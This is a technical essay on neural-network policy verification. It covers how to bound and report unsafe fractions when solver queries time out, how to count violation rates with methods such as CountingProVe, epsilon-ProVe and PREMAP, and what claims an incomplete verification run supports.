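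Some queries go unresolved for reasons other than the time limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran software verifiers on neural-network code with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive results came close to the limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds, because many of the tools rejected the problem. Rejected queries may have a different unsafe rate from timed-out ones, so an analysis should make separate assumptions about each group. This distinction hardly matters in the navigation study, because only one of the 451 unresolved cycle queries ended in an error.

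### How the fraction changes with the time limit

Two invented studies, A and B, each have 100 queries, of which 40 are unsafe. In study A, the solver finds most violations early and takes longer to prove safety. In study B, simple bounds quickly prove many policies safe, but the violations occupy tiny regions that take hours to find.

| Time limit | A: SAT, UNSAT | A: resolved-only | A: bounds | B: SAT, UNSAT | B: resolved-only | B: bounds |
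|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20, 5 | 80% | 20–95% | 2, 30 | 6% | 2–70% |
| 4 hours | 32, 20 | 62% | 32–80% | 10, 48 | 17% | 10–52% |
| 12 hours | 38, 40 | 49% | 38–60% | 24, 57 | 30% | 24–43% |
| No limit | 40, 60 | 40% | 40% | 40, 60 | 40% | 40% |

As the time limit increases, the resolved-only fraction falls in study A and rises in study B, although the policies stay the same. With a 12-hour limit, A looks 19 percentage points less safe than B. With longer limits, the worst-case bounds only move inwards, and they contain the true value at every limit.

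Statisticians would describe SAT and UNSAT as competing outcomes, because each query can end in only one of them. The natural plot has two curves, one for the share of *all* queries that have returned SAT by time t and one for the share that have returned UNSAT. The first curve is the lower bound on the unsafe fraction, and 1 minus the second is the upper bound.

A query that has returned UNSAT can't return SAT later, so it still counts in the total when we calculate the share of queries that have returned SAT. A common mistake is to plot only the SAT answers and treat each UNSAT query as if it had dropped out of the study. Suppose that six of ten queries return UNSAT in the first hour, and two of the other four return SAT in the second. The correct share after two hours is two out of ten, but dropping the six UNSAT queries would make it two out of four.

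The resolved-only fraction rises when the newest answers contain a larger share of SAT than the earlier ones, and falls when they contain a smaller share. The log therefore shows whether the fraction was rising or falling when the run reached the limit.

Late answers are also a better guide to the unresolved queries than early ones, because they come from harder queries. Between 4 and 12 hours, study A gains 6 SAT and 20 UNSAT answers, so 23% of the new answers are SAT. If 23% of the 22 remaining queries were also SAT, the unsafe fraction would be 43%. The same calculation for study B gives 36%. Both estimates are closer to the true 40% than the fractions calculated from resolved queries alone, 49% and 30%, but they are still guesses. In study B, 16 of the 19 remaining queries are unsafe, a much higher share than among the late answers. We can't do this calculation for the navigation study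 because Amir and colleagues give only rough run times, not individual ones.

A longer horizon has much the same effect as a shorter time limit. Suppose one more step triples the time every query in study A takes but leaves the true answers unchanged. A 12-hour limit then gives the same counts as a 4-hour limit did before, and the resolved-only fraction rises from 49% to 62%. A reader might conclude that the policies become less safe over longer runs, although only the number of missing answers has changed.

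In the navigation study, the unsafe fraction differs too much between horizons for timeouts to explain. All the one-step collision queries finished, and the verifier found a violation in 91% of them, while at most 47.7% of the twelve-step queries can be unsafe. But the properties and margins also differ, so this doesn't mean that a longer horizon makes policies safer.

Extra work on selected queries can also distort the resolved-only fraction. Suppose someone runs a gradient search on DDQN's 270 unresolved queries and finds 50 violations. The resolved-only fraction rises from 44.8% to 54%, partly because the search can return SAT but never UNSAT. The worst-case lower bound rises to 31.2% and the upper bound stays at 73.5%, but both remain correct regardless of which queries we chose to work on.

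### Where worst-case bounds come from

The same problem arises in surveys when some people don't reply. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with proposing, in 1989, an analysis that assumes nothing about why answers are missing. The data show how many answers are missing and how the available ones are distributed, but not what the missing ones would have been. For a yes-or-no question, the missing answers could be all "no" or all "yes", so the gap between the lower and upper bounds equals the share of answers that are missing. DDQN's bounds are therefore 52 percentage points apart, and PPO's only 13.

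Narrowing the bounds requires more data or an assumption, because the study's counts would be the same whether all 451 unresolved cycle queries were safe or all were unsafe. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) calls bounds of this kind sharp, meaning that any other valid range calculated from the same data must contain them.

Using the resolved-only fraction avoids the wide range by assuming that missing answers have the same distribution as available ones, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". *Coping with Inductive Risk* warns that this assumption may greatly reduce credibility, and it is particularly doubtful for timeouts.

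The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, reports that the statistician William Cochran used them in 1953 for surveys with missing data, then abandoned them because the results were often too conservative. It adds that bounds on the difference between two groups often include zero, so they don't show which group does better.

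This is the case for DDQN and Reinforce. DDQN's unsafe fraction could be anywhere from 24 points lower than Reinforce's to 49 points higher. PPO's is between 0.2 and 35 points lower than Reinforce's. The bounds for PPO and Reinforce are also wide, but they are just enough to show that Reinforce has more unsafe queries.

The objection has some merit when the bounds don't settle a question. A developer choosing between DDQN and Reinforce gets no help from a range in which either could be much worse. But answering the question with the resolved-only fraction requires an assumption that readers may not notice. It is better to state the assumption and show how the result depends on it.

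Stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*. There are many options between assuming nothing about timeouts and assuming that they are random.

### Sensitivity tables

The simplest sensitivity table recalculates the unsafe fraction for several values of q:

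| Assumed unsafe rate among unresolved queries | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.5% | 24.0% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 26.2% | 12.1% |
| 25% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 17.3% |
| 75% | 60.5% | 40.3% | 20.6% |
| 100% | 73.5% | 45.8% | 23.8% |

In each row, the assumed rate is the same for all three algorithms. PPO is the safest in every row, and DDQN is the least safe in all but the first.

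The rates could also differ between algorithms, as they do among the resolved queries. DDQN has more unsafe queries than Reinforce if its own rate exceeds a threshold that depends on Reinforce's:

| Unsafe rate among Reinforce's unresolved queries | DDQN is worse if its own rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 25.7% |
| 75% | 36.2% |
| 100% | 46.7% |

DDQN has a lower overall unsafe fraction than Reinforce only if the unsafe share of its unresolved queries is below a threshold. This threshold is always less than half, because DDQN has so many more unresolved queries. If 30.7% of Reinforce's unresolved queries are unsafe, the same rate as among its resolved ones, the threshold is 17.7%, whereas 44.8% of DDQN's resolved queries are unsafe. The reported order is therefore likely, but a reader who believes that most of DDQN's timeouts are unfinished proofs of safety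 can reasonably reject it.

DDQN could have fewer unsafe queries than PPO only if more than 82% of PPO's unresolved queries were unsafe and fewer than 4.4% of DDQN's were.

Another option is to limit how far q can be from r. For example, we might assume that the unsafe rate among an algorithm's unresolved queries is at least half and at most twice the rate among its resolved ones:

| Assumption | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
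|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5–73.5% | 24.0–45.8% | 10.8–23.8% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 33.2–68.1% | 27.4–37.4% | 11.6–14.0% |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 37.0–56.4% | 28.5–34.0% | 11.9–13.2% |
| Same rate | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

With a factor of 2, PPO is clearly the safest, but the ranges for DDQN and Reinforce overlap until the factor is reduced to about 1.7. If the two rates could differ by more than that, the order of DDQN and Reinforce is uncertain. The data don't favour one factor over another, so the analyst should choose the range of assumptions before seeing the results they give.

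Rerunning a random sample of the unresolved queries with a longer limit can replace some of the assumptions with data. Suppose we run 30 of DDQN's 270 unresolved queries, chosen at random, on a second solver with a much longer limit, and 12 return SAT, 8 return UNSAT and 10 remain unresolved. Between 40% and 73% of the sample is then unsafe. If the same is true of all 270, DDQN's unsafe fraction lies between 42% and 60%, before allowing for sampling error. The sample has to be random because the queries that look easiest to finish may not be typical.

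A few more answers are sometimes enough to settle which algorithm has the fewest unsafe queries. If a search found 13 violations among DDQN's unresolved queries, DDQN would have at least 125 unsafe queries, one more than the most PPO can have. PPO would then have the fewest of the three algorithms, whatever the answers to the remaining queries. Guaranteeing that DDQN has more unsafe queries than Reinforce would take 127 more violations if Reinforce's unresolved queries stayed unresolved, but fewer if some of them turned out to be safe.

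### Verification papers that report both bounds

Researchers who verify image classifiers have reported both bounds for years. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated what they call the adversarial error, the share of test images that a network can misclassify after a small change. Each violation they found raised the lower bound, and each proof of robustness reduced the upper bound. They stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image. These are four of their results for handwritten digits, with each pixel changing by at most 0.1:

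| Network | Training method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified, with linear programming | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional | adversarial examples | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | adversarial examples | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| One hidden layer of 500 units | certified, with semidefinite programming | 14.36% | 30.81% |

The solver finished every image for the first and third networks, so their errors are exact. The first two networks have the same architecture, but we can't say which is more robust, because the exact error for the first lies inside the range for the second. The fourth network has by far the widest range, yet it is certainly less robust than any of the others. Whether a range is too wide therefore depends on which networks we want to compare.

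For the fourth network, Tjeng and colleagues' solver timed out on 372 images for which a different verifier had already proved robustness. The test set has 10,000 images, so adding those proofs would reduce the upper bound from 30.81% to 27.09%. Results from several solvers combine easily in this way if the solvers are sound and answered the same queries.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) also reports both bounds, and the training method again affects the gap between them. The exact solver finished on networks trained with certified bounds, so the two bounds matched. It timed out on networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and the gap was especially large for some of the normally trained ones.

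Reporting only one bound can make a network that is easy to verify look safer, relative to other networks, than it is. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) warn in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network can be robust on most images and still have a low *proven* share because the verifier is too slow. For one digit classifier, their verifier proved robustness on only 19 of 100 images when allowed an hour per image. After they changed the training to set more of the weights to zero, it proved robustness on 89% of images when allowed two minutes per image.

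The average solving time for the first network was 2,970 of the 3,600 seconds allowed, so most of the other 81 images probably timed out. The first network's true robustness could be anywhere from 19% to nearly 100%. The 70-point rise shows that the second network is far easier to verify, but we can't tell whether it is more robust.

VNN-COMP in effect uses the lower bound on the unsafe fraction when it scores its entrants. Troxell and colleagues explain that if no tool finds a valid violation, the organisers treat the property as true, even if some tools timed out. This is a practical way to award points when nobody knows the correct answers. But anyone who uses those labels to calculate how many benchmark networks are unsafe will count networks whose violations were not found as safe.

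## Measuring how much of the state space is unsafe

To pick the least bad of the 752 navigation policies that violated a collision property, a developer needs each policy's violation rate, which is the share of allowed inputs on which it breaks the property. A SAT answer shows only that at least one such input exists, so it can't be used to rank the policies. The share is counted in points for inputs on a grid and measured by volume for real-valued inputs.

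### Why counting is harder than finding

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. The proof uses the same kind of translation from 3-SAT that shows verification to be NP-hard. Each solution of the 3-SAT problem becomes exactly one violating input, so a fast way to count violations would also be a fast way to count 3-SAT solutions, and nobody knows of one.

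Approximate counting can be hard too. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) notes that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true count, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Such an answer would have to be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it would settle the original SAT-or-UNSAT question. Estimating the rate to within a few percentage points is much easier, and random sampling does it well, but telling a very small rate from zero is hard.

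### Splitting until every region is settled

The exact algorithm in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* uses an ordinary verifier and works on one region of inputs at a time:

1. Ask whether the region contains a violation. If the answer is UNSAT, the whole region is safe.
2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains an input that obeys the property. If the answer is UNSAT, the whole region is unsafe.
3. If both answers are SAT, cut the region in half and start again on each half.

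The violation rate is the total size of the unsafe regions divided by the size of the original range.

Take the absolute-value network again, with x between −1 and 1, and count any output of 0.6 or more as a violation. The true rate is 40%. The first cut, at 0, settles nothing because both halves contain safe and unsafe inputs. After that, the algorithm makes steady progress:

| Rounds of cuts | Proven safe | Proven unsafe | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
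|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% and 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% and 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% and 50% |
| 5 | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 37.5% and 43.75% |

With real-valued inputs, the splitting would never end, because repeated halving never puts a cut at exactly 0.6. Marzari and colleagues therefore treat the inputs as points on a fine grid, so the splitting has to end.

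In this example, only two regions remain undecided after each round. With d inputs, the border between safe and unsafe states usually has d − 1 dimensions. Halving the width of the regions along every input halves the undecided volume but multiplies the number of undecided regions by about 2^(d−1). That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for the nine inputs of a navigation policy.

For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. For networks with five or ten inputs and hidden layers of the same size, it had not finished after 24 hours. It also timed out on every aircraft network that Marzari and colleagues tried.

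### What an interrupted count still proves

A count that stops early still gives bounds on the violation rate, as each row of the table shows. Suppose that at the time limit the algorithm has proven 50% of the volume safe and 20% unsafe, leaving 30% undecided. The violation rate is then between 20% and 50%, because the undecided volume could be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The worst-case bounds on the share of unsafe queries use the same reasoning. If a query about a region times out, the region stays undecided.

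We can then sample the undecided 30%. Suppose we draw 300 states from it at random, run the policy on each and find no violation. If a share u of the undecided part were unsafe, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row would be (1 − u)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when u is about 1%. So we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the undecided part, or 0.3% of the whole range, is unsafe. The violation rate is therefore certain to be at least 20%, and is at most about 20.3% with 95% confidence.

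With the proofs, the same number of samples gives a much more precise estimate. If we had drawn 300 states from the whole range and found 20% of them unsafe, the 95% interval would have run from about 16% to 25%.

If 30 of the 300 samples had been violations, the unsafe share of the undecided part would be between about 7% and 14%, and the total between about 22% and 24%. Either way, three conditions apply:

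- The samples must be uniform over the undecided volume, so a region twice as large needs twice the chance of being drawn.
- We have to fix the number of samples beforehand. Someone who draws batches of 300 until one contains no violations will get a bound that is too low.
- The 5% risk of error applies to each policy separately. If we did this for all 780 navigation policies, up to 39 of the bounds could be wrong on average.

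### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues also propose CountingProVe, which replaces most of the splitting with random choices. It samples some violating inputs and cuts the region at their median along one input dimension, so that about half the violations fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining region is small enough to count its violations exactly, and the algorithm multiplies that count by 2^s.

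Any particular violating input survives s coin flips with probability 1/2^s, however the cuts are placed, so the estimate is right on average. A single estimate can still be much too high, so the algorithm divides it by 2^β, where β is a small number the user chooses. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The reduced estimate is therefore above the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The algorithm repeats the procedure t times and reports the smallest result. This result is too high only if all t results are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

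Running the same procedure on the inputs that obey the property gives a lower bound on the safe share, and therefore an upper bound on the violation rate. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, each bound fails with probability at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. Both bounds therefore hold with probability at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state for the interval.

For a five-input network on which the exact count timed out, CountingProVe gave a range of 48.6% to 52.2% in about two hours. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it performs poorly when the violation rate is around 1% or less. One reason is that the algorithm divides its estimate of the safe share by 2^β. With β = 0.02, this lowers the estimate by 1.4%, so the upper bound on the violation rate would be 1.4% even for a perfectly safe network and perfect cuts. Lowering that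 bound to 0.1% at the same confidence would require β of about 0.0014 and t of about 4,850, roughly 14 times as many repetitions.

For one aircraft network, CountingProVe had bounded the violation rate between 0% and 2.54% after about four hours, whereas α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that the rate was zero.

Plain sampling is also hard to improve on when we only need the rate. On another aircraft network, CountingProVe took about four hours to give a range of 0.45% to 5.01%. In the later paper, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random inputs for the same network and property. This took 0.6 seconds and gave a rate of 0.75%, with a 95% sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points. Both methods give only probabilistic guarantees, so CountingProVe's extra hours added very little here.

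### Finding out where the unsafe states are

A developer who wants to retrain a policy, or stop it from acting in dangerous states, needs to know where those states are as well as how many there are. ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, uses sampling rather than a solver to divide the input range into boxes labelled safe or unsafe. It labels a box safe if every sample in it is safe and unsafe if every sample is unsafe. If the samples are mixed, it cuts the box in half and samples each half, repeating this until the boxes reach a minimum size.

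The guarantee comes from the formula we used for the 300 samples. If n samples from a box are all safe, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the box is safe. Guaranteeing this for all the boxes at once takes more samples. For up to 10,000 boxes, about 3,200 samples per box are enough to guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that no box labelled safe is more than 0.5% unsafe. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. A box labelled safe can therefore still contain violations.

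On one two-input network, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5% of the range safe in 0.4 seconds, while the exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%. On the aircraft network with a sampled violation rate of 0.75%, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.5% of the range in 27 seconds. The remaining 2.5% is more than three times the sampled rate because some safe states lie in boxes that also contain unsafe ones.

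Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds a guaranteed share of the safe volume, but the theorem requires the smallest box to take up more than 1 − R of the whole range (0.5% in their experiments). They allowed up to 18 cuts, which makes the smallest boxes about 0.0004% of the range. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the good coverage they measured.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs instead of samples to locate the unsafe states. Given a forbidden output, it computes one set that contains only inputs producing that output and another that contains all such inputs. The first gives a lower bound on the violation rate and the second an upper bound. Both sets consist of polytopes, whose sides can be slanted. The user can stop the refinement at any time and still have valid sets.

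The absolute-value network shows why shape matters. PREMAP bounds the output from below by a linear function of the input, such as y ≥ x. Every x of at least 0.6 must then give an output of at least 0.6, so PREMAP finds the right-hand half of the violating set without any cuts. After one cut at 0, the bound y ≥ −x gives the other half, and PREMAP has the exact answer, which the halving algorithm never reaches.

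In a test on a network that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots, computing exactly which inputs it assigns to the first lot took 52 minutes. PREMAP took about a second to compute each of two approximations of this set, with areas 95.7% and 109.2% of the true area. The true area is about a quarter of the input range, so the approximations bound that share between roughly 24% and 27%.

These sets are certain to be valid, but their volumes are less certain because Zhang and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They do this because exact volumes of polytopes take a lot of computation. A user who needs a fully proven rate has to compute the volumes exactly at the end.

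### The 2026 comparison

The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these methods on several tasks. They include VCAS, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and Dubin's rejoin, a harder task in which one aircraft must join another in formation. RF-ProVe is a newer sampling-based method from the same group as ε-ProVe.

| Method | VCAS: coverage | VCAS: time | Dubin's rejoin: coverage | Dubin's rejoin: time |
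|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 s | – | – |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

"Coverage" here is the share of the *unsafe* states that the method located. If 10% of the VCAS states were unsafe, the unsafe regions PREMAP found would make up 9.1% of the whole range. This figure would be a lower bound on the violation rate, and the table alone gives no upper bound.

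PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method on VCAS, but it did less work because it stops when it reaches a coverage that the user sets. Results this close to 90% suggest that 90% was the target, so the missing 9.2% isn't evidence that PREMAP had reached its limit. The exact method might also have found most of the unsafe states well before it finished.

The sampling-based methods are faster than PREMAP, and on Dubin's rejoin they also found more unsafe states. But the survey reports errors of 0.02% to 0.06% for them on VCAS and 0.3% on Dubin's rejoin, compared with none for PREMAP. These errors hardly matter for estimating a rate, though a label with an error rate can't establish that a particular region contains no violations.

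### Violations within k steps

All these experiments concern single decisions. For longer horizons, the natural measure is the share of starting states from which a violation occurs within k steps. This share is well defined when the policy is fixed and the environment is deterministic, because each starting state then leads to exactly one run. The share never falls as k grows.

A starting state has to include everything that affects the run, even if the policy doesn't receive it as input. At the start of a left cycle, the robot's seven laser beams miss five of the twelve directions it will later face. The unsafe share is therefore measured over the distances in all twelve directions, together with the angle and distance to the target.

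The exact algorithm also works over many time-steps if unrolled queries replace the single-step ones. But it may need thousands of these queries, and one twelve-step query can already take hours. Queries over smaller regions have tighter bounds and run faster, so the total time is less than thousands of times that of the original query but is still likely to be impractical.

An over-permissive transition relation can stop the bounds from converging. In the system x′ = x − |x|, with starting states from 0 to 1, every run goes straight to 0. If a second state of 0.5 or more counts as bad, the true rate is therefore zero. But suppose the query allows any x′ between 0 and x. For starting states below 0.5, no permitted run is bad, so the algorithm proves them safe. For those above 0.5, some permitted runs are bad and others are not, so the query for a bad run and the query for a safe run both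 return SAT, however small the region is. The bounds stay at 0% and 50%, and only a tighter transition relation can improve them.

### When simulation is enough

If we have a faithful simulator and know the distribution of starting states, we can estimate the unsafe share by running the policy from randomly drawn starts and counting violations. The computation per run grows only in proportion to the horizon k. The number of runs needed for a given error in percentage points doesn't depend on the horizon, the size of the network or the number of inputs.

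The navigation study's cycle queries would be easy to sample in this way. A random situation consists of 14 numbers, and checking it takes at most twelve evaluations of a network with 32 ReLUs. Checking ten thousand situations would probably take seconds, and would estimate the share that leads to a left cycle with an error of about one percentage point at most. Any situation that violated the property by the required margin would also settle the query as SAT.

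Rare violations need far more runs. With 95% confidence, ruling out a rate above r takes about 3/r runs without a violation:

| Rate to rule out | Runs without a violation | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single UNSAT answer brings the bound to zero, which no number of runs can do. The 2026 survey lists rare events over long horizons among the field's open problems.

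*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs* describes violations that simulation missed. The researchers trained 25 agents to cross a grid with obstacles and ran each for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, without a collision. They then used the verification tool ProVe to search the ranges of inputs in which an obstacle is next to the agent, and found that between 0.05% and 0.09% of these inputs made the agent move into the obstacle.

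The 120,000 sampled states came from those the agents normally visit, where violations are much rarer than in the verified ranges. The result is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that verification finds violations that random sampling can't. We would expect the same number of random draws from the verified ranges to include about 60 to 110 violations, or 6 to 11 if only one in ten draws were next to an obstacle. When the researchers instead started the agents near the violating inputs, 1.1% to 2.1% of runs ended in a collision. For agents that steer a Turtlebot, the collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary runs to 17–23%.

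### When a share of volume is a probability

A violation rate equals the probability of a violation only if every allowed state is equally likely. Marzari and colleagues assume this when they describe the rate as the probability of violating the property under uniform random sampling. A deployed policy rarely encounters states uniformly, because its actions influence which states it reaches next.

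The absolute-value network's output exceeds the 0.6 limit on 40% of its input range. The probability of a violation is about 0.3% if x is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but close to 100% if x is usually near 1 or −1.

Even when all states are weighted uniformly, the unsafe share depends on the units. Suppose a laser reading ranges from 0.2 to 1 metre and a policy fails whenever the reading is below 0.3 metres. The failures take up 12.5% of the range, but they would take up 42% if the network received 1 divided by the distance instead. A ranking of policies by violation rate is therefore only as meaningful as the choice of ranges and units. When we know how likely the states are, we can add up the probabilities of the safe and unsafe regions instead of their volumes. An interrupted count then bounds the actual probability of a violation.

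Estimating safety from random runs doesn't work if the environment includes an opponent who chooses the worst case. Suppose an opponent picks one of three moves at each of twelve steps, and only one sequence makes the policy fail. An opponent who knows that sequence can cause the failure every time, but random play finds it on average once in 531,441 runs, so it takes about 1.6 million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

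The useful measure is the share of starting states from which at least one sequence of moves leads to a violation. We can estimate it by sampling starting states and running the verifier on each one, with the start fixed and the opponent's moves left open. Fixing the start removes many of the free inputs, so these queries should be easier than the original, though some may still time out. If 200 sampled starts give 30 SAT results, 150 UNSAT and 20 timeouts, then between 15% and 25% of the sample is unsafe. Extending that range to all starting states adds sampling error.

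## What an incomplete verification run supports

Developers often have to choose a policy while some queries are still unresolved. Each outcome supports a limited claim, and summaries tend to stretch it:

| Outcome | Strongest true claim | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, and the run replays | From this starting state, the policy breaks the property | The policy often fails |
| UNSAT at horizon k | No k-step run that the query allows breaks the property by the required margin | The policy never fails |
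| UNSAT up to k = 8, timeouts from k = 9 | No violation exists at k up to 8, and longer runs are undecided | The property holds |
| Timeout alone | This solver did not finish within this limit on this machine | The policy is probably safe |
| Proof for some of the starting states | Every run from those states is safe up to the proven horizon | The system is safe |
| Failed certificate | This certificate does not prove the property | The system is unsafe |

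The claims based on UNSAT answers and proofs also assume that the solver worked correctly.

Even a replayed violation may come from a slightly different system from the one in use. To verify Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues replaced its activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it. They also changed Pensieve and DeepRM so that both always take the highest-scoring action. Some of the original systems have extra rules that override the network's bad decisions. A SAT answer therefore shows that the verified variant fails, and the run must be replayed on the system in use to support a claim about that system.

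Choosing actions at random can also change the answer. In the navigation study, Amir and colleagues verified deterministic versions of the Reinforce and PPO policies. If a robot instead picks "left" with 90% probability in each of the twelve directions, it completes a full circle only 28% of the time. It eventually stops turning left, so it isn't stuck for ever. An UNSAT answer doesn't apply to the random policy either, because that policy sometimes turns left where "left" is not the highest-scoring action.

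A proof for a small part of the starting set can still be useful. CORA's cart-pole proof covers only 2.6% of the original starting set's volume, but if a backup controller can bring the system into that part, the proof then applies for as many steps as CORA verified.

### Whether a long search suggests safety

A twelve-hour search that times out without finding a violation is evidence of a policy's safety only if the solver times out more often on safe queries than on unsafe ones.

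Suppose 300 of 1,000 queries are unsafe. Within the time limit, solver A finds violations in 80% of the unsafe queries and proves 60% of the safe ones. This leaves 60 unsafe and 280 safe queries unresolved, so a query that times out has an 18% chance of being unsafe, down from 30% before the run. Solver B finds violations in 40% of the unsafe queries and proves 80% of the safe ones within the same limit. It leaves 180 unsafe and 140 safe queries unresolved, so the chance rises to 56%.

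We need both rates for queries like our own to draw the inference. We can estimate what share of violations the solver finds by planting some in similar policies, although planted violations may be harder or easier to find than natural ones. The solver's progress through its search tree is a poor substitute for these rates, because branches of equal weight in the tree can cover input regions of very different sizes. Ruling out 97% of the tree may therefore not rule out 97% of the inputs.

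Testing can lead to the same inference. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The test supports this conclusion only weakly, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, we can rule out only rates above about three failures per million miles. The conclusion also assumes that traffic stays the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

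### Whether short horizons predict long ones

Some answers carry over to other horizons. If a system can always take another step, a run that reaches a bad state within k steps also counts as a violation at every longer horizon. A SAT result therefore holds at longer horizons, and an UNSAT result holds at shorter ones. Violations that contain a loop also carry over to longer horizons. whiRL found a two-step violation in which Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Since Aurora can repeat the loop, this implies a violation at every larger k.

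An UNSAT result for the first k states, including the initial one, does not rule out a bad state later. Suppose a state starts at 0, rises by 0.1 at every step and is bad once it reaches 1.2. The queries return UNSAT for every k from 1 to 12 and SAT from 13 on. A safe system would give the same first twelve answers.

To extend the result to later steps, we need a proof that covers them, such as an invariant or a successful inductive step. In a system with N states, checking N steps is also enough, because the shortest run to a bad state never visits a state twice. No such limit exists when the states are real-valued. For Aurora under heavy loss, only the later k-induction proof established what happens beyond k = 8.

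A proof over a longer horizon also relies more on the transition relation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model of the environment is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, the confidence is 89% for twelve steps and 37% for a hundred.

### Whether an unresolved policy can rank with the safe ones

If unresolved queries count as safe, a policy can pass just because it is hard to verify. Of the 260 left-cycle queries on DDQN policies, 56 returned SAT, 77 returned UNSAT and 127 were unresolved. Under this rule, 78% of the policies would pass, although the solver proved the property for only 30%.

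It is fairer to give each policy a range for its number of violations. Here are three invented policies with six queries each:

| Policy | SAT | UNSAT | Unresolved | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0–2 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Policy A has fewer violations than C whatever the missing answers are, but it could have more or fewer than B. If we had good reason to think each of A's unresolved queries is less than 50% likely to be unsafe, we would expect A to have fewer than one violation on average and could rank it above B. Otherwise, we need at least one more answer to rank them. The ranking also assumes that all six properties matter equally, which is doubtful when some concern collisions and others only wasted time.

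### A reporting form

Readers can draw these conclusions for themselves if the report on a run contains the right details. This is how the form looks for one entry in the navigation study's results, the left-cycle queries on Reinforce policies:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policies | 260, from 52 random seeds, treated as deterministic |
| Property | never turns left twelve times in a row |
| Margin | "left" must lead by at least 0.159 at every step |
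| Environment assumptions | fixed obstacles, exact 30° turns, no sensor noise, all laser readings and the target at least 0.2 away |
| Horizon | 12 |
| Solver and version | Marabou, version not stated |
| Hardware | not stated |
| Limits | 12 hours (elapsed or processor time not stated), 2 GB |
| Outcomes at k = 12 | 5 SAT, 185 UNSAT, 70 unresolved (all timeouts, except possibly one solver error) |
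| Unsafe fraction | between 1.9% and 28.8% (resolved-only: 2.6%) |
| Answers checked | violations tried on a physical robot, number not stated; no proofs for UNSAT |

A study that covers several horizons needs to report outcomes separately for each one. The study's downloadable archive may supply some of the missing information. Eliyahu and colleagues name their processor and memory in the paper itself and state that they used a single thread.

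Each policy has only one left-cycle query, so the unsafe fraction of queries is also the unsafe fraction of policies. Separating the two directions also shows that between 46.2% and 62.7% of the Reinforce policies can get stuck turning *right*, which the combined figure of 30.7% obscures. For left cycles alone, the unsafe fraction among resolved queries is lower for Reinforce (2.6%) than for PPO (11.6%), the reverse of their order in the combined results, although the worst-case bounds overlap.

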